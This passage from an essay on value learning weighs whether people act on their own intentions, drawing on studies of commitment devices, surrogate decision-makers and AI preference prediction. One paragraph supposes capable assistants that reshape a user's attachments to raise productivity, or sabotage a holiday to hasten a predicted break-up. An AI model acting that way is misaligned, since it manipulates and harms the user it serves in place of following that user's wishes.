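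In his rejoinder, Sugden accepts the easy cases and Ted's, but doubts that approval after the event is as stable as Sunstein assumes. In one of Sunstein's examples, a patient named Thomas agrees to an operation because his doctor stresses the benefits. Sugden imagines that, shortly before surgery, Thomas looks at a website that stresses the risks, and wishes he had refused. Since Thomas's judgement depends on how the decision is framed, he can't use it to choose the frame.

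They also disagree about how common cases like Ted's are. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70% agreed that they did. Sugden replies that the question covered every area of life and any problem, however small, and that its opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. He would prefer to count how many people use devices for restraining themselves. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a button that let gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts, and they used it about 3,000 times a week, or roughly once for every 900 users. That is not a good measure either, since most users may have had no gambling problem, and some who did may have avoided the button because of it.

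*The Econ within or the Econ above*, a later defence of preference purification, tries to do without an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how a perfect reasoner would arrive at them. This avoids the odd psychology, because an economist can ask whether Savage's preferences are consistent without supposing that a more rational Savage exists inside him. But there was more than one way to make them consistent, and structural rationality alone would not have determined which preference he should give up. Sugden still defends the charge against more recent critics in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*.

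### A smoker with three parts

Kulveit and Hadshar model a person as several parts and a rule for combining them, rather than looking for one element that represents the whole person. In this model, aligning with the rule's output, with the parts, or with a better rule can require different actions.

Suppose the smoker has three parts: one wants nicotine, one wants healthy lungs, and one wants company. Each part rates Thursday's options out of 10. The ratings used here are invented.

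| Option | Craving | Lungs | Company | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She smokes alone while her friend goes inside | 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| She smokes while her friend stays to talk | 10 | 0 | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| They share a cigarette | 6 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 4 |
| She chews nicotine gum and they both go inside | 3 | 9 | 9 | 21 | 3 |
| She goes home | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Under her present, crude rule, the part of her with the strongest feelings takes over and chooses the first thing that will satisfy it. So she asks her friend for a cigarette and tells him to go in without her. If he aligns with the rule's output, he gives her one and leaves.

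If he tries to align with the parts, he cannot give each one its favourite option, because going home is best for her lungs and returning to the bar is best for her wish for company. But he can look for a Pareto improvement, a change that is better for at least one part and worse for none. The only available Pareto improvement over her smoking alone is for him to stay and talk while she smokes.

If he uses a better rule, he might choose the highest total and offer her the gum. But an equally respectable rule does as well as possible for the least satisfied part, and under that rule they share a cigarette. Kulveit and Hadshar mention Pareto-optimal rules, which never pick an option if another is better for at least one part and worse for none. Here that requirement excludes only smoking alone. The totals also depend on how much weight each part's scores get. If the craving's scores counted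 double, smoking in company would beat the gum by 26 to 24, and the model provides no way to decide whether they should.

Kulveit and Hadshar give examples of how each approach could go wrong in a capable AI. Suppose you ask an assistant to make you more productive. If it serves only that request, it might make you stop caring about your friends, family and hobbies, because they take attention away from work. If you asked an assistant that served your parts to book a holiday with your partner, it might notice that after years of reflection you would leave him, and book somewhere horrible to hasten the break-up.

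Giving every part of a person more time and intelligence to bargain with the others does not clearly help. Some values are easier to work out than others, so the parts holding them might gain an advantage unrelated to their importance. Kulveit and Hadshar cite a theorem by the AI researcher Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs. Over time, a Pareto-optimal policy must give more weight to the parties that better predict what the machine will observe. If that applied to a person's parts, a part could lose influence because it was bad at forecasting, which Kulveit and Hadshar call "somewhat cruel".

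A person's wishes about how to resolve her conflicts could in principle determine the rule. On Sunday, the smoker might say that her lungs should always outrank her craving. But Kulveit and Hadshar expect such wishes to conflict too, and they suspect that many combinations of wishes and rules would be stable once a person had settled into one.

The model probably makes people's intentions look more definite than they are, because it assigns each part of a person its own goals. If the smoker's wish for company depends on whether they can hear music from the bar, then so do the scores in the table.

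### Interpreting and constructing what people want

*Goodhart: Endgame*, by the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner, describes an uncertainty more basic than conflicts between parts of a person. Steiner argues that an observer who knew the exact state of Steiner's brain could still draw different conclusions about what he wants. This is a stronger claim than the theorem that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's goals, because it would hold even if the observer had all the physical evidence.

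Describing what a person wants requires choosing a model of them. In one model of the smoker, her craving is a malfunction, so she wants to quit and sometimes fails. In another, the craving is one of her desires, so she wants to smoke and sometimes makes resolutions she doesn't keep. The two models could predict her behaviour about equally well. Steiner thinks several such models can be acceptable at once, and that it's a mistake to treat them as competing guesses about one hidden truth.

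This affects how Steiner understands Goodhart's law, which is usually explained by comparing a proxy with what people truly value. If there are no true values, a researcher can only compare one set of inferred values with another, and strong optimisation may make the two diverge. Steiner grants that the usual comparison works in easy cases, where people were wrong about what a proxy would lead to. For example, any sensible model of what the boat-racing agent's developers wanted would include the agent finishing the race.

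He proposes choosing between models of people by learning how they want others to model them. He acknowledges that this is circular, because finding out how someone wants to be understood already requires a way of understanding them. He considers the circle acceptable and thinks people need no deep justification for wanting an AI to reason about them in a particular way. One difficulty is that the smoker's answer might change from day to day. She might call her craving an illness on Sunday and as much a part of her as her resolutions on Thursday.

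Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people construct their preferences through contact with tools, institutions and one another, rather than having a finished set that their choices reveal. They cite evidence that more people favour a medical treatment when doctors describe its survival rate than when they describe its death rate, even though the probabilities are the same. People also tend to like an option more after choosing it, particularly if their initial preference was weak.

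Their model therefore makes a person's preferences part of the system that an AI acts on:

(*x*<sub>t+1</sub>, *θ*<sub>t+1</sub>, *b*<sub>t+1</sub>) ~ P( · | *x*<sub>t</sub>, *θ*<sub>t</sub>, *b*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>, *m*<sub>t</sub>).

Here *x* is the state of the world, *θ* the person's preferences, *b* her beliefs, *a* what the AI does, and *m* the way its designers have set up the interaction, such as the order in which the AI lists options. In the formula, the probabilities of tomorrow's world, preferences and beliefs depend on today's values of all five. An AI's actions can therefore change the preferences by which its user will later judge it.

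Kanwal and Tran require, among other things, that at the end of the period the person does not strongly wish things had gone differently. A system could meet this requirement by changing her until she liked whatever had happened, so they also call for limits on manipulation and on conflict between her short-term wants and her longer-term commitments. A stricter rule, which they attribute to Carroll and colleagues, allows only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences she might have. Kanwal and Tran object that this rule would often recommend doing nothing.

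Kanwal and Tran still give the system a target, the person's "true experienced well-being", which it can only estimate. This target fits poorly with their view of preferences, because if interaction shapes what people care about, it may also affect how much each part of their experience contributes to their well-being. But without some such standard, they would find it hard to say why one way of shaping a person is worse than another.

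The constructivist view also allows for definite intentions, because an intention that arose by chance can still guide what someone does next. Even if the smoker resolved to quit only because she saw a poster on Saturday, she did intend to quit by Monday.

### What survives without a definite target

A partly indefinite target can still have clear cases. Nobody can say how many hairs a man has to lose before he is bald, but some men are obviously bald. Similarly, no acceptable interpretation of the smoker includes a wish for her friend to poison her. In the table, smoking alone never does better than smoking in company, whatever weight each part gets. An agent could do what is right under all the acceptable interpretations, avoid what is wrong under all of them, and ask when they conflict. Steiner hopes for something similar, an AI that lands "somewhere in the fuzzy blob of values" that people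 could reasonably attribute to us.

There may be fewer clear cases as an agent becomes more powerful. A commenter on Kulveit and Hadshar's essay suggested that an AI could simply do what people say and avoid causing damage, since death and bodily harm are easier to define than human values. Another commenter asked in reply whether uploading someone's mind to a computer would count as killing them, a question that doesn't come up in ordinary life but might with a superintelligence.

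Steiner wants AI systems to be cautious about pushing the world into such unfamiliar conditions. He doubts that they would lead to some indescribably good future, and expects instead that the idea of human preferences would stop making sense. A commenter on his essay pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies. His caution also has a drawback when the stakes are ordinary. Outside the bar, the friend has to decide whether to offer gum or a cigarette, and the acceptable interpretations support different answers.

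Intentions can help here because they are often more definite than preferences. There may be no answer to whether cake or fruit is better for Joe, but he can decide at breakfast to have fruit. He then has an intention that the cafeteria display could lead him to abandon. People often make commitments because their preferences don't settle a question. The smoker's resolution is such a commitment, so her friend has a reason to treat it as more than just one score among several. He would still need to know whether she had abandoned it or was merely failing to keep it.

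If someone really has no definite intention about something, the critics cannot count their behaviour as a failure to act on one. When Joe takes the cake without having decided anything, no method of aligning him has failed. This weakens the premise that methods of aligning humans fail, because the premise then covers only people like Ted and the smoker, who have made up their minds and still do something else.

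The critics can still appeal to Großmann's point that human intentions don't define a single target. If a person has no complete and correct set of intentions, no agent can match it, however capable or obedient the agent is. This argument holds even if a superintelligence is no harder to align than a person, but it rules out only a perfect match. An agent can still respect or violate the intentions that people do have, and whether those are enough to guide it depends on what it has to decide. Sunday's resolution is enough to guide the friend on Thursday, but a system planning the next forty years of the smoker's life would soon face choices that none of her resolutions covered.

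## How far people fail to act on their own intentions

Psychologists use the term "intention-behaviour gap" for people's failure to do what they have decided to do. They have studied it mostly in health behaviour. In a typical study, researchers ask people how strongly they intend to exercise five times a week, then record weeks or months later how often they actually exercised.

### Two ways to measure the gap

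*Beyond the cross-section* (2025) describes two main approaches. One measures how much of the variation in people's behaviour their intentions explain. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) combined meta-analyses covering 465 studies and found an average correlation of 0.42 between intention and later behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that intentions explained about 18% of the variation. In studies that also took account of past behaviour, the correlation fell to 0.22, since someone who already runs every morning will probably both intend to run and do so. A newer meta-analysis, *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025), covered 92 studies of exercise with 47,548 participants and found almost the same correlation, 0.41.

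The other approach sorts people into four groups by whether they intended to act and whether they did. Prestwich and colleagues (2015) trace it to work by Orbell and Sheeran in 1998. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a study of flu vaccination in Hong Kong, reports Sheeran's finding that, by this method, about 47% of people who intend to do something fail to do it.

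A correlation can hide how many intentions fail. Take two invented samples, each with 100 people who intend to exercise and 100 who don't.

| | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to exercise, and did | 53 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| Did not intend to, but did anyway | 13 of 100 | 47 of 100 |
| Correlation | 0.43 | 0.43 |

In sample A, nearly half the people who intend to exercise don't, compared with only about one in eight in sample B. The correlation between intention and exercise is the same in both samples because many people in sample B exercise without having planned to. They lower the correlation even though they haven't failed to act on an intention, so the critics need to count failed intentions, as Sheeran does, rather than rely on a correlation.

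His 47% is an average over many kinds of behaviour, and people do much worse at quitting smoking. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) cite a finding that 46% of American smokers seriously tried to stop in 1993–94, while only 5.7% went a month or more without cigarettes.

### What happens when intentions change

Neither measure shows that intentions cause behaviour. The morning runner might keep running out of habit even if she stopped intending to. Webb and Sheeran's *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) therefore collected 47 experiments. In each, researchers randomly assigned people to a programme that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group, then measured what both groups did.

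They expressed the results as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. The programmes raised intentions by 0.66 and changed behaviour by 0.36. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average participant scored higher than about 75% of the comparison group on intention, but only about 64% on behaviour.

Conner and Norman still call this the most comprehensive meta-analysis of its kind. They also report two narrower ones, by Rhodes and Dickau on exercise and by McDermott and colleagues (2016) on exercise and healthy eating.

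| Meta-analysis | Experiments | Change in intention (*d*) | Change in behaviour (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Intentions probably deserve credit for only part of these changes in behaviour. Webb and Sheeran found 15 further experiments in which the programme barely moved intentions (0.07), and behaviour still changed by 0.20. Suppose those 15 show what such programmes achieve by other routes, such as giving people confidence. The extra change in behaviour that came with the extra change in intention would then be

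(0.36 − 0.20) / (0.66 − 0.07) ≈ 0.27,

or about a quarter of a standard deviation in behaviour for each standard deviation in intention. Dividing 0.36 by 0.66 would have suggested about half. The calculation is crude, because the two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways. But intentions do seem to matter, since the programmes that changed them most also tended to change behaviour most, with a correlation of 0.57.

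These experiments are weaker evidence for the critics than they look. They measured how strongly people intended something, so a programme could raise someone's score by moving her from "probably not" to "perhaps", without producing a commitment she could break. The researchers were also mostly trying to persuade people, whereas the smoker had already persuaded herself by Sunday and wanted help following through on Thursday.

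### Plans, locks and deposits

The kind of help that takes the least effort is an if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention. A person names a situation and decides in advance what to do in it. A smoker who is trying to quit might plan, "If someone offers me a cigarette outside the bar, I'll go back inside." She then doesn't have to notice the danger and work out a response while she is craving nicotine. *The Best Laid Plans* describes such planning as a step that follows a decision and helps people carry it out.

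In experiments, researchers ask participants to make a plan, so getting people to plan is hardly a problem, though they can still ignore the plan later. *Implementation intentions and goal achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) pooled such experiments and found that the plans help people reach their goals. Consistent with this, in the exercise studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, planning when to exercise, planning for obstacles and monitoring one's own behavior accounted for part of the link between intending to exercise and exercising. That evidence is correlational, though, and determined people may simply plan more.

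Commitment devices go further by letting people restrict their own later choices. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) tested one with a rural bank in the Philippines. Customers could open a savings account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen, with exceptions for a medical emergency, a death in the family or moving away. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so its main attraction was the restriction on withdrawals. Most customers who opened one also bought a locked money box that only the bank had the key to.

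The bank offered the account to 710 randomly chosen customers, and 202 of them (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings in the group offered the account had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) relative to a control group. That was 81% of the average customer's starting balance. The average includes everyone who turned the account down, so if the offer did nothing for them, the people who accepted gained roughly four times as much. But the researchers counted only money at this bank, and some of the increase may have come from savings elsewhere.

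A commitment can be useful without being binding. Ashraf and colleagues describe an American scheme, Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agreed in advance to put part of their future pay rises into their pensions. They could undo this by filling in a form, but most didn't, and over 40 months they went from saving 3.5% of their income to 13.6%. This wasn't a randomised trial, and some might have saved more anyway.

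Giné and colleagues worked with the same Philippine bank to offer smokers a contract. Bank staff approached people in the street, and those who signed deposited at least 50 pesos, about $1. For six months they could add money but not withdraw it, and in most cases a bank employee collected deposits each week. At the end of the six months, the smokers took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned their money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed.

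Of 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 (11%) signed. A year after the offer, and six months after the contracts had ended, the bank gave a surprise test to everyone its staff could find. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, of whom about 9% to 15% passed. The ranges reflect different assumptions about people who never took the test. A third group was offered cards with graphic pictures, such as blackened lungs. Almost everyone accepted a card, but the cards had no significant effect. A year later, only about 6% of the smokers who had received one said they used it to resist cigarettes.

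The control group also gives a rough measure of the gap. At the start, about 56% of its members predicted they would quit within six months. Even if everyone who passed the surprise test had made that prediction, roughly three-quarters of those who made it were smoking a year later.

The smokers who signed cannot account for the whole effect. In the largest round of the trial, the bank offered the contract to 515 people. Only 49 signed, and nine of those passed the surprise test. Even if none of the nine would have quit otherwise, they added only 1.7 percentage points to the group's pass rate. The group's rate was 3.0 points higher than the control group's, counting everyone who missed the test as a smoker. Giné and colleagues suggest that hearing about the contract may have encouraged some people who declined it. The 3.0-point difference could also be due to chance, since it isn't statistically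 significant by the usual standard.

J-PAL's summary, *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, adds that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money and how much from the collectors' visits. Karlan and Zinman belonged to J-PAL, a research network. Their paper discloses that Karlan was also president of a company that offers commitment contracts online and that Zinman was one of its advisers.

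### Whether the effects last

Thirty scientists designed 54 four-week digital programmes to get people to exercise, and *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) tested them on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. During the four weeks, 45% of the programmes significantly increased gym visits, by between 9% and 27%. The best programme paid a bonus to people who came back after missing a workout. The bonus was worth nine cents, according to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site.

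Those percentages represent small changes in behaviour. Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, points out that the control group went to the gym 1.48 times a week, so the successful programmes added between 0.14 and 0.40 visits a week. Over the four weeks, the best programme produced fewer than two extra visits per person. Academics, practitioners and ordinary people who predicted the effects overestimated them about tenfold.

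After the programmes ended, only 8% still had a measurable effect. Others may have had small lasting effects that went undetected, because each programme had only about 1,000 participants. Collins calculates that a comparison between groups of that size would reliably detect a difference of about 0.32 visits a week. A lasting gain of 0.05 visits would be easy to miss, though it would also be of little use to anyone trying to get fit. The effect of the smokers' contract, by contrast, was still there six months after the smokers last had money at stake.

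### Who accepts the help

Low take-up matters because a commitment device can't help people who don't choose it. Of the smokers who received the bank's offer, 54% said they would quit within six months, but only 11% were willing to bet on it. Some who refused may have felt sure they could quit without it, while others may have expected to fail and lose their money. They may also have been short of cash, or wary of a stranger asking for money in the street.

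The people who accept these offers tend to know their own weakness. Ashraf and colleagues asked customers to choose between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and then between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. About 27% were less patient about the immediate choice than about the distant one, which suggests that they would abandon a plan to wait when the time came. Women who answered this way were more likely to open the locked account. The result for men was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. Among smokers, 66% of those who signed the contract already tried to avoid situations that made them want to smoke, compared with 51% of those who declined.

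So these trials provide little evidence about how the same constraints would affect people who don't want them. Ashraf and colleagues warn against using their results to predict the effect of a compulsory pension scheme. The gym members had also volunteered for a programme to build better exercise habits, so they were probably keener to exercise than most people who pay for a gym and never go.

Choosing a constraint doesn't guarantee success either. Two-thirds of the smokers who signed failed the six-month test, losing 277 pesos on average and, in one case, more than 2,600. They may have been worse off than if nobody had approached them, although Giné and colleagues note that several reported spending less on cigarettes, and that failed attempts can make eventual success more likely. The smokers who passed had deposited about four times as much on average, but this doesn't show that a bigger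 deposit would have helped the others quit, because people who were more determined to quit probably felt safer depositing more.

### Why people don't do what they intended

A figure like Sheeran's 47% combines several kinds of failure, and some of them have nothing to do with alignment.

Forgetting is a lapse in competence by Christiano's definition. Luke, the heart patient in Sunstein's example, isn't pursuing another goal when he forgets a dose, and a reminder is enough to help him.

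Temptation is the cause that best supports the critics. The smoker outside the bar remembers her decision but acts against it because, at that moment, she wants a cigarette more. *The Moderating Power of Impulsivity* reports six studies, covering behaviors such as drug use and diet, in which the link between intending to change and changing depended on how impulsive people were. The cards with the lungs suggest that reminders do little against temptation. A deposit might help, because it gives her a reason to refuse that she will still care about on Thursday.

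Other people change their minds. Someone might resolve in January to go to the gym on Tuesdays, then decide in February to learn Spanish on Tuesdays instead. A researcher who asks about the gym in March will count this as a failure to act on an intention, although she only revised it. Conner and Norman cite a study in which intention and behaviour had a correlation of 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable, and only 0.27 among those whose intentions shifted. Revised intentions may therefore explain a good deal of the gap between intention and behaviour. It is hard to say how much, because giving in to temptation can look like a change of mind, and people may describe it as one. Telling the two apart depends partly on whether the reflective intention is the true one.

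People can also fail to act on their intentions because they lack the means. A parent with two jobs and no car may intend to swim every week and never get to the pool. Conner and Norman report that intentions predict health behaviour less well among people in more deprived circumstances, perhaps because the same goal is harder for them to reach. Someone who fails for this reason is not misaligned with their own intentions, just as an assistant who can't book a table at a closed restaurant is not disloyal.

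Finally, some stated intentions were never sincere. When a stranger asks a smoker whether she would like to quit, the polite answer is yes. Anyone who says yes only out of politeness hasn't failed to act on an intention, because she never had one. Even a sincere wish to stop someday doesn't commit a smoker to stopping this year. In the Philippine trial, 73% of the smokers who received the offer said they wanted to stop at some point in their lives, but only 18% wanted to stop now.

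Only temptation, then, is clearly a failure of self-alignment. It is common, and no method in these trials reliably removes it. But about half of the people who intend to do something do it, and the trials raised success rates, usually modestly and mainly among volunteers. This success is partial and depends on the person's cooperation.

Methods differ in how much they depend on the person's cooperation. An if-then plan works only if, on Thursday night, the smoker does what she planned. A locked savings account needs the customer's cooperation mainly on the day she signs. Afterwards the bank will generally refuse to release the money however much she regrets her decision, though it cannot make her deposit any.

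## How well anyone can learn what a person wants

The Philippine bank didn't have to guess what its customers wanted, because they chose the date or the amount themselves. A friend, a nurse or an AI system often has to work out what someone wants from what she says and does. People start doing this before they can speak in full sentences. If nobody could do it, the critics would have another reason for pessimism, since an agent can't reliably serve intentions it can't discover.

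### Reading intentions in infancy

In 1995 the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff published an experiment in which 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something with an unfamiliar object, such as pull it apart. They never saw the adult succeed. When the children got the object, they tended to do what the adult had tried to do rather than copy the failed attempt.

Psychologists still use the task. *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism* reports that children with autism were as good as other children at completing actions that an experimenter had tried and failed to complete. Some psychologists suspect that the task shows an understanding of desires rather than intentions. In response, the study draws on the philosopher John Searle's view that a desire is fulfilled however the desired outcome comes about, while an intention is fulfilled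 only when the person carries it out. If every cigarette factory burned down, a smoker's desire to live without cigarettes would be fulfilled, but she wouldn't have carried out her intention to quit. The study argues that a child who completes an unfinished action has recognised an intention, but grants that the task may also partly measure an understanding of desire.

*The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)* describes a test of whether toddlers know that other people's desires differ from their own. The experimenter tastes the child's favourite of two foods, broccoli and crackers, and says "Eww!", then tastes the other and says "Yum!" She holds out her hand midway between the plates and asks for some. The child passes by giving her the food the child likes less, which earlier research found children could do at 18 months. In another test, the experimenter flaps the lid of a box and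 says "Whoops!", then presses a button and says "There!" Earlier research found that one-year-olds copied the deliberate action but not the accident.

Some kinds of intention are harder to read than others. According to earlier studies collected in *Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills in Typically Developing Infants and Children*, infants at 14 months will help someone get an out-of-reach object, but they don't understand a glance meant to direct them to a hidden toy until about 24 months.

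All these tests have an obvious right answer. The adult has one goal and no conflicting feelings about it, and nobody asks the child whether the adult would still want to pull the toy apart after thinking it over.

### Reasoning back from actions to goals

In 2009 the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum described this kind of understanding as inverse planning. An observer assumes that a person acts sensibly given what she believes and wants, then asks which beliefs and wants would have made her actions likely.

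A common model of acting "sensibly" makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(*α* × the action's expected value to the person). If *α* is 0, she acts at random, and as *α* grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

Suppose a woman leaves her office for lunch. There is a noodle bar next door and a vegetarian café ten minutes away. The observer thinks that she is equally likely to be a fan of either, that a fan values a meal at 3 in her favourite place and 1 in the other, and that the walk costs her 1. Let *α* be 1. To a fan of the café, the café is worth 3 − 1 = 2 and the noodle bar 1, so she goes to the café with probability e²/(e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73. To a fan of noodles, the café is worth 0 and the noodle bar 3, so she goes to the café with probability 1/(1 + e³) ≈ 0.05. If she walks to the café, the chance that she is a fan of it is

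(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.94.

If both places had been next door, the same choice would have left the observer only 88% sure. The walk is extra evidence because people don't usually walk farther for something they like less.

The corresponding method in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour, given an assumption about how the agent plans. Knowing someone's goal is often more useful than copying her behaviour. If the café moves, an assistant that has inferred that she likes its food can direct her to the new address, but one that has learned only her route will direct her to the old one.

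Researchers usually assume that people choose well apart from random slips, but many mistakes aren't random. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A system that assumed only random slips could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

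### How often relatives guess right

Medical research has directly tested how well people know what someone close to them wants. When a patient can't make decisions, doctors often turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. To measure how well surrogates do this, researchers separately give patients and surrogates the same hypothetical scenarios. In one, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke and is unlikely to wake up. The question is whether doctors should try to restart the patient's heart if it stops.

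David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 of these studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), which covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. The surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no difference.

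The finding about discussion is surprising, and not every study supports it. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review in which the median accuracy was 71%, includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs that linked earlier discussion to a 29% increase in accuracy. In another study, surrogates did better if they had listened to the patient discuss their values with a member of the research team. Perhaps ordinary conversations don't cover what surrogates need to know. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that discussing end-of-life wishes appears only to make surrogates less likely to answer "I don't know."

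The percentages can mislead. Another study with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs about treatment for a stroke. In one scenario, which offered a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so anyone who answered "yes" for every patient would have been right 97.5% of the time.

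A statistic called kappa corrects for this. It is 0 if two people agree no more often than chance would produce, given how often each of them says yes, and 1 if they always agree. Here 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates said yes, so they would have agreed by chance in 0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 95.1% of cases. Kappa is therefore

(0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18.

That was the best result of the four scenarios. The worst was a kappa of −0.02, for the scenario about joining a particular kind of clinical trial.

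*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) compared surrogates' predictions with those of a crude rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest.

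So surrogates who had often known the patient for decades did no better than a stranger with a rule about the average American. Shalowitz and colleagues say nobody knows why surrogates make so many mistakes. Perhaps knowing the patient helps, but surrogates' own wishes bias their judgement. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people thought they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. It suggests that some apparent misjudgements come from differences in how much risk each partner will accept.

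Patients also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. The paper also claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. If chance means a coin toss, that claim understates the 68% average, but it is close to the result of the stroke study.

These results probably understate how well people understand each other in daily life. The smoker's friend can ask her what she meant, and she can correct him if he gets it wrong. A surrogate can't ask the patient or be corrected, and neither of them may have faced the decision before. But the surrogates in these studies weren't sitting beside a dying relative, and Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that stress and grief make real decisions less accurate. An AI system making an irreversible decision without time to ask would be more like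 the surrogate than the friend.

### Programs that predict patients' choices

Researchers have begun to test whether AI can do better than relatives. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic information, another used the kind of data found in medical records, and a third added more about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners. The best reached 70.6%, slightly above the 68% that surrogates averaged in the 2006 review, but the study covered only one yes-or-no question.

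Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a more ambitious proposal to adapt a language model to an individual patient using data produced by or about them. They admit that nobody could fully check its predictions. The patient can't answer when the decision has to be made, and may die as a result of it. Even if she recovers, the illness may have changed her, so her answer afterwards may differ from the one she would have given before. Earp and colleagues therefore recommend testing the model with the method researchers already use on surrogates, supplemented where possible by studies of people close to losing the capacity to decide.

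They also cite a language model, personalised with interviews, and report that it predicted people's preferences, attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy. They describe this as approaching the consistency with which people repeat their own answers after two weeks. A predictor can be right more often than people repeat their own answers. Suppose a patient would say yes to a treatment on nine days out of ten. If researchers ask her twice, she gives the same answer both times with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, whereas someone who always predicts "yes" is right 90% of the time.

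Language models have done less well when they had to learn an individual's preferences from a few examples of her choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 answers from 50 artificial patients, modelled on people with a history of cancer. After 28 sample answers from a patient, it predicted her other choices with about 70% accuracy. In a test that varied the number of samples, accuracy was 53% with five and 64% with ten, then levelled off. Cheng and colleagues call their results comparable to those of surrogates, although the model and the surrogates answered different questions. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* adds that results of around 70% come from data in which patients had similar preferences, which are easier to predict. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so where it stopped improving is weak evidence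 about current systems.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether several language models could predict which of two patients a person would give a donated kidney to. Showing the models 20 of the person's other decisions helped little or not at all. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time when the person had to pick a patient, and 76% when the person could also be undecided. So the examples contained enough information to learn from, but the language models didn't reliably use it.

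These programs have therefore matched or slightly beaten people at something people do badly. That may count as human-level value learning, but it is much less accurate than a powerful system would need to be to act safely on its own conclusions. Even a program that predicted every choice perfectly might be wrong about what the person wanted.

### One doughnut and three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, start with an observer who can already predict everything a person would do in every situation. They call this complete pattern of behaviour the person's policy, *π*. The observer wants to explain it as the product of two things:

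- a reward function *R*, which gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants it;
- a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour, and which includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

An explanation fits if *p*(*R*) = *π*, meaning that someone with wants *R* and way of planning *p* would follow exactly this person's policy, *π*. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes them fit. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

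Suppose a man passes a shop, goes in and buys a doughnut. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Value of buying | Value of walking past | How he chooses | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational and fond of doughnuts | 1 | 0 | takes the option with the highest value | bring him doughnuts |
| Perversely irrational and averse to them | −1 | 0 | takes the option with the lowest value | keep doughnuts away from him |
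| Indifferent and habitual | 0 | 0 | buys one whatever the values are | nothing in particular |

Watching him for another year wouldn't help, because an observer can extend each explanation to fit whatever he does. If he starts walking past the shop on Fridays, the observer can say that he now prefers to skip Fridays, that he hates skipping them, or that his habit has changed. In most problems of this kind, an observer can narrow down the answer by seeing the person in new situations, but here all three explanations predict the same behavior in every situation.

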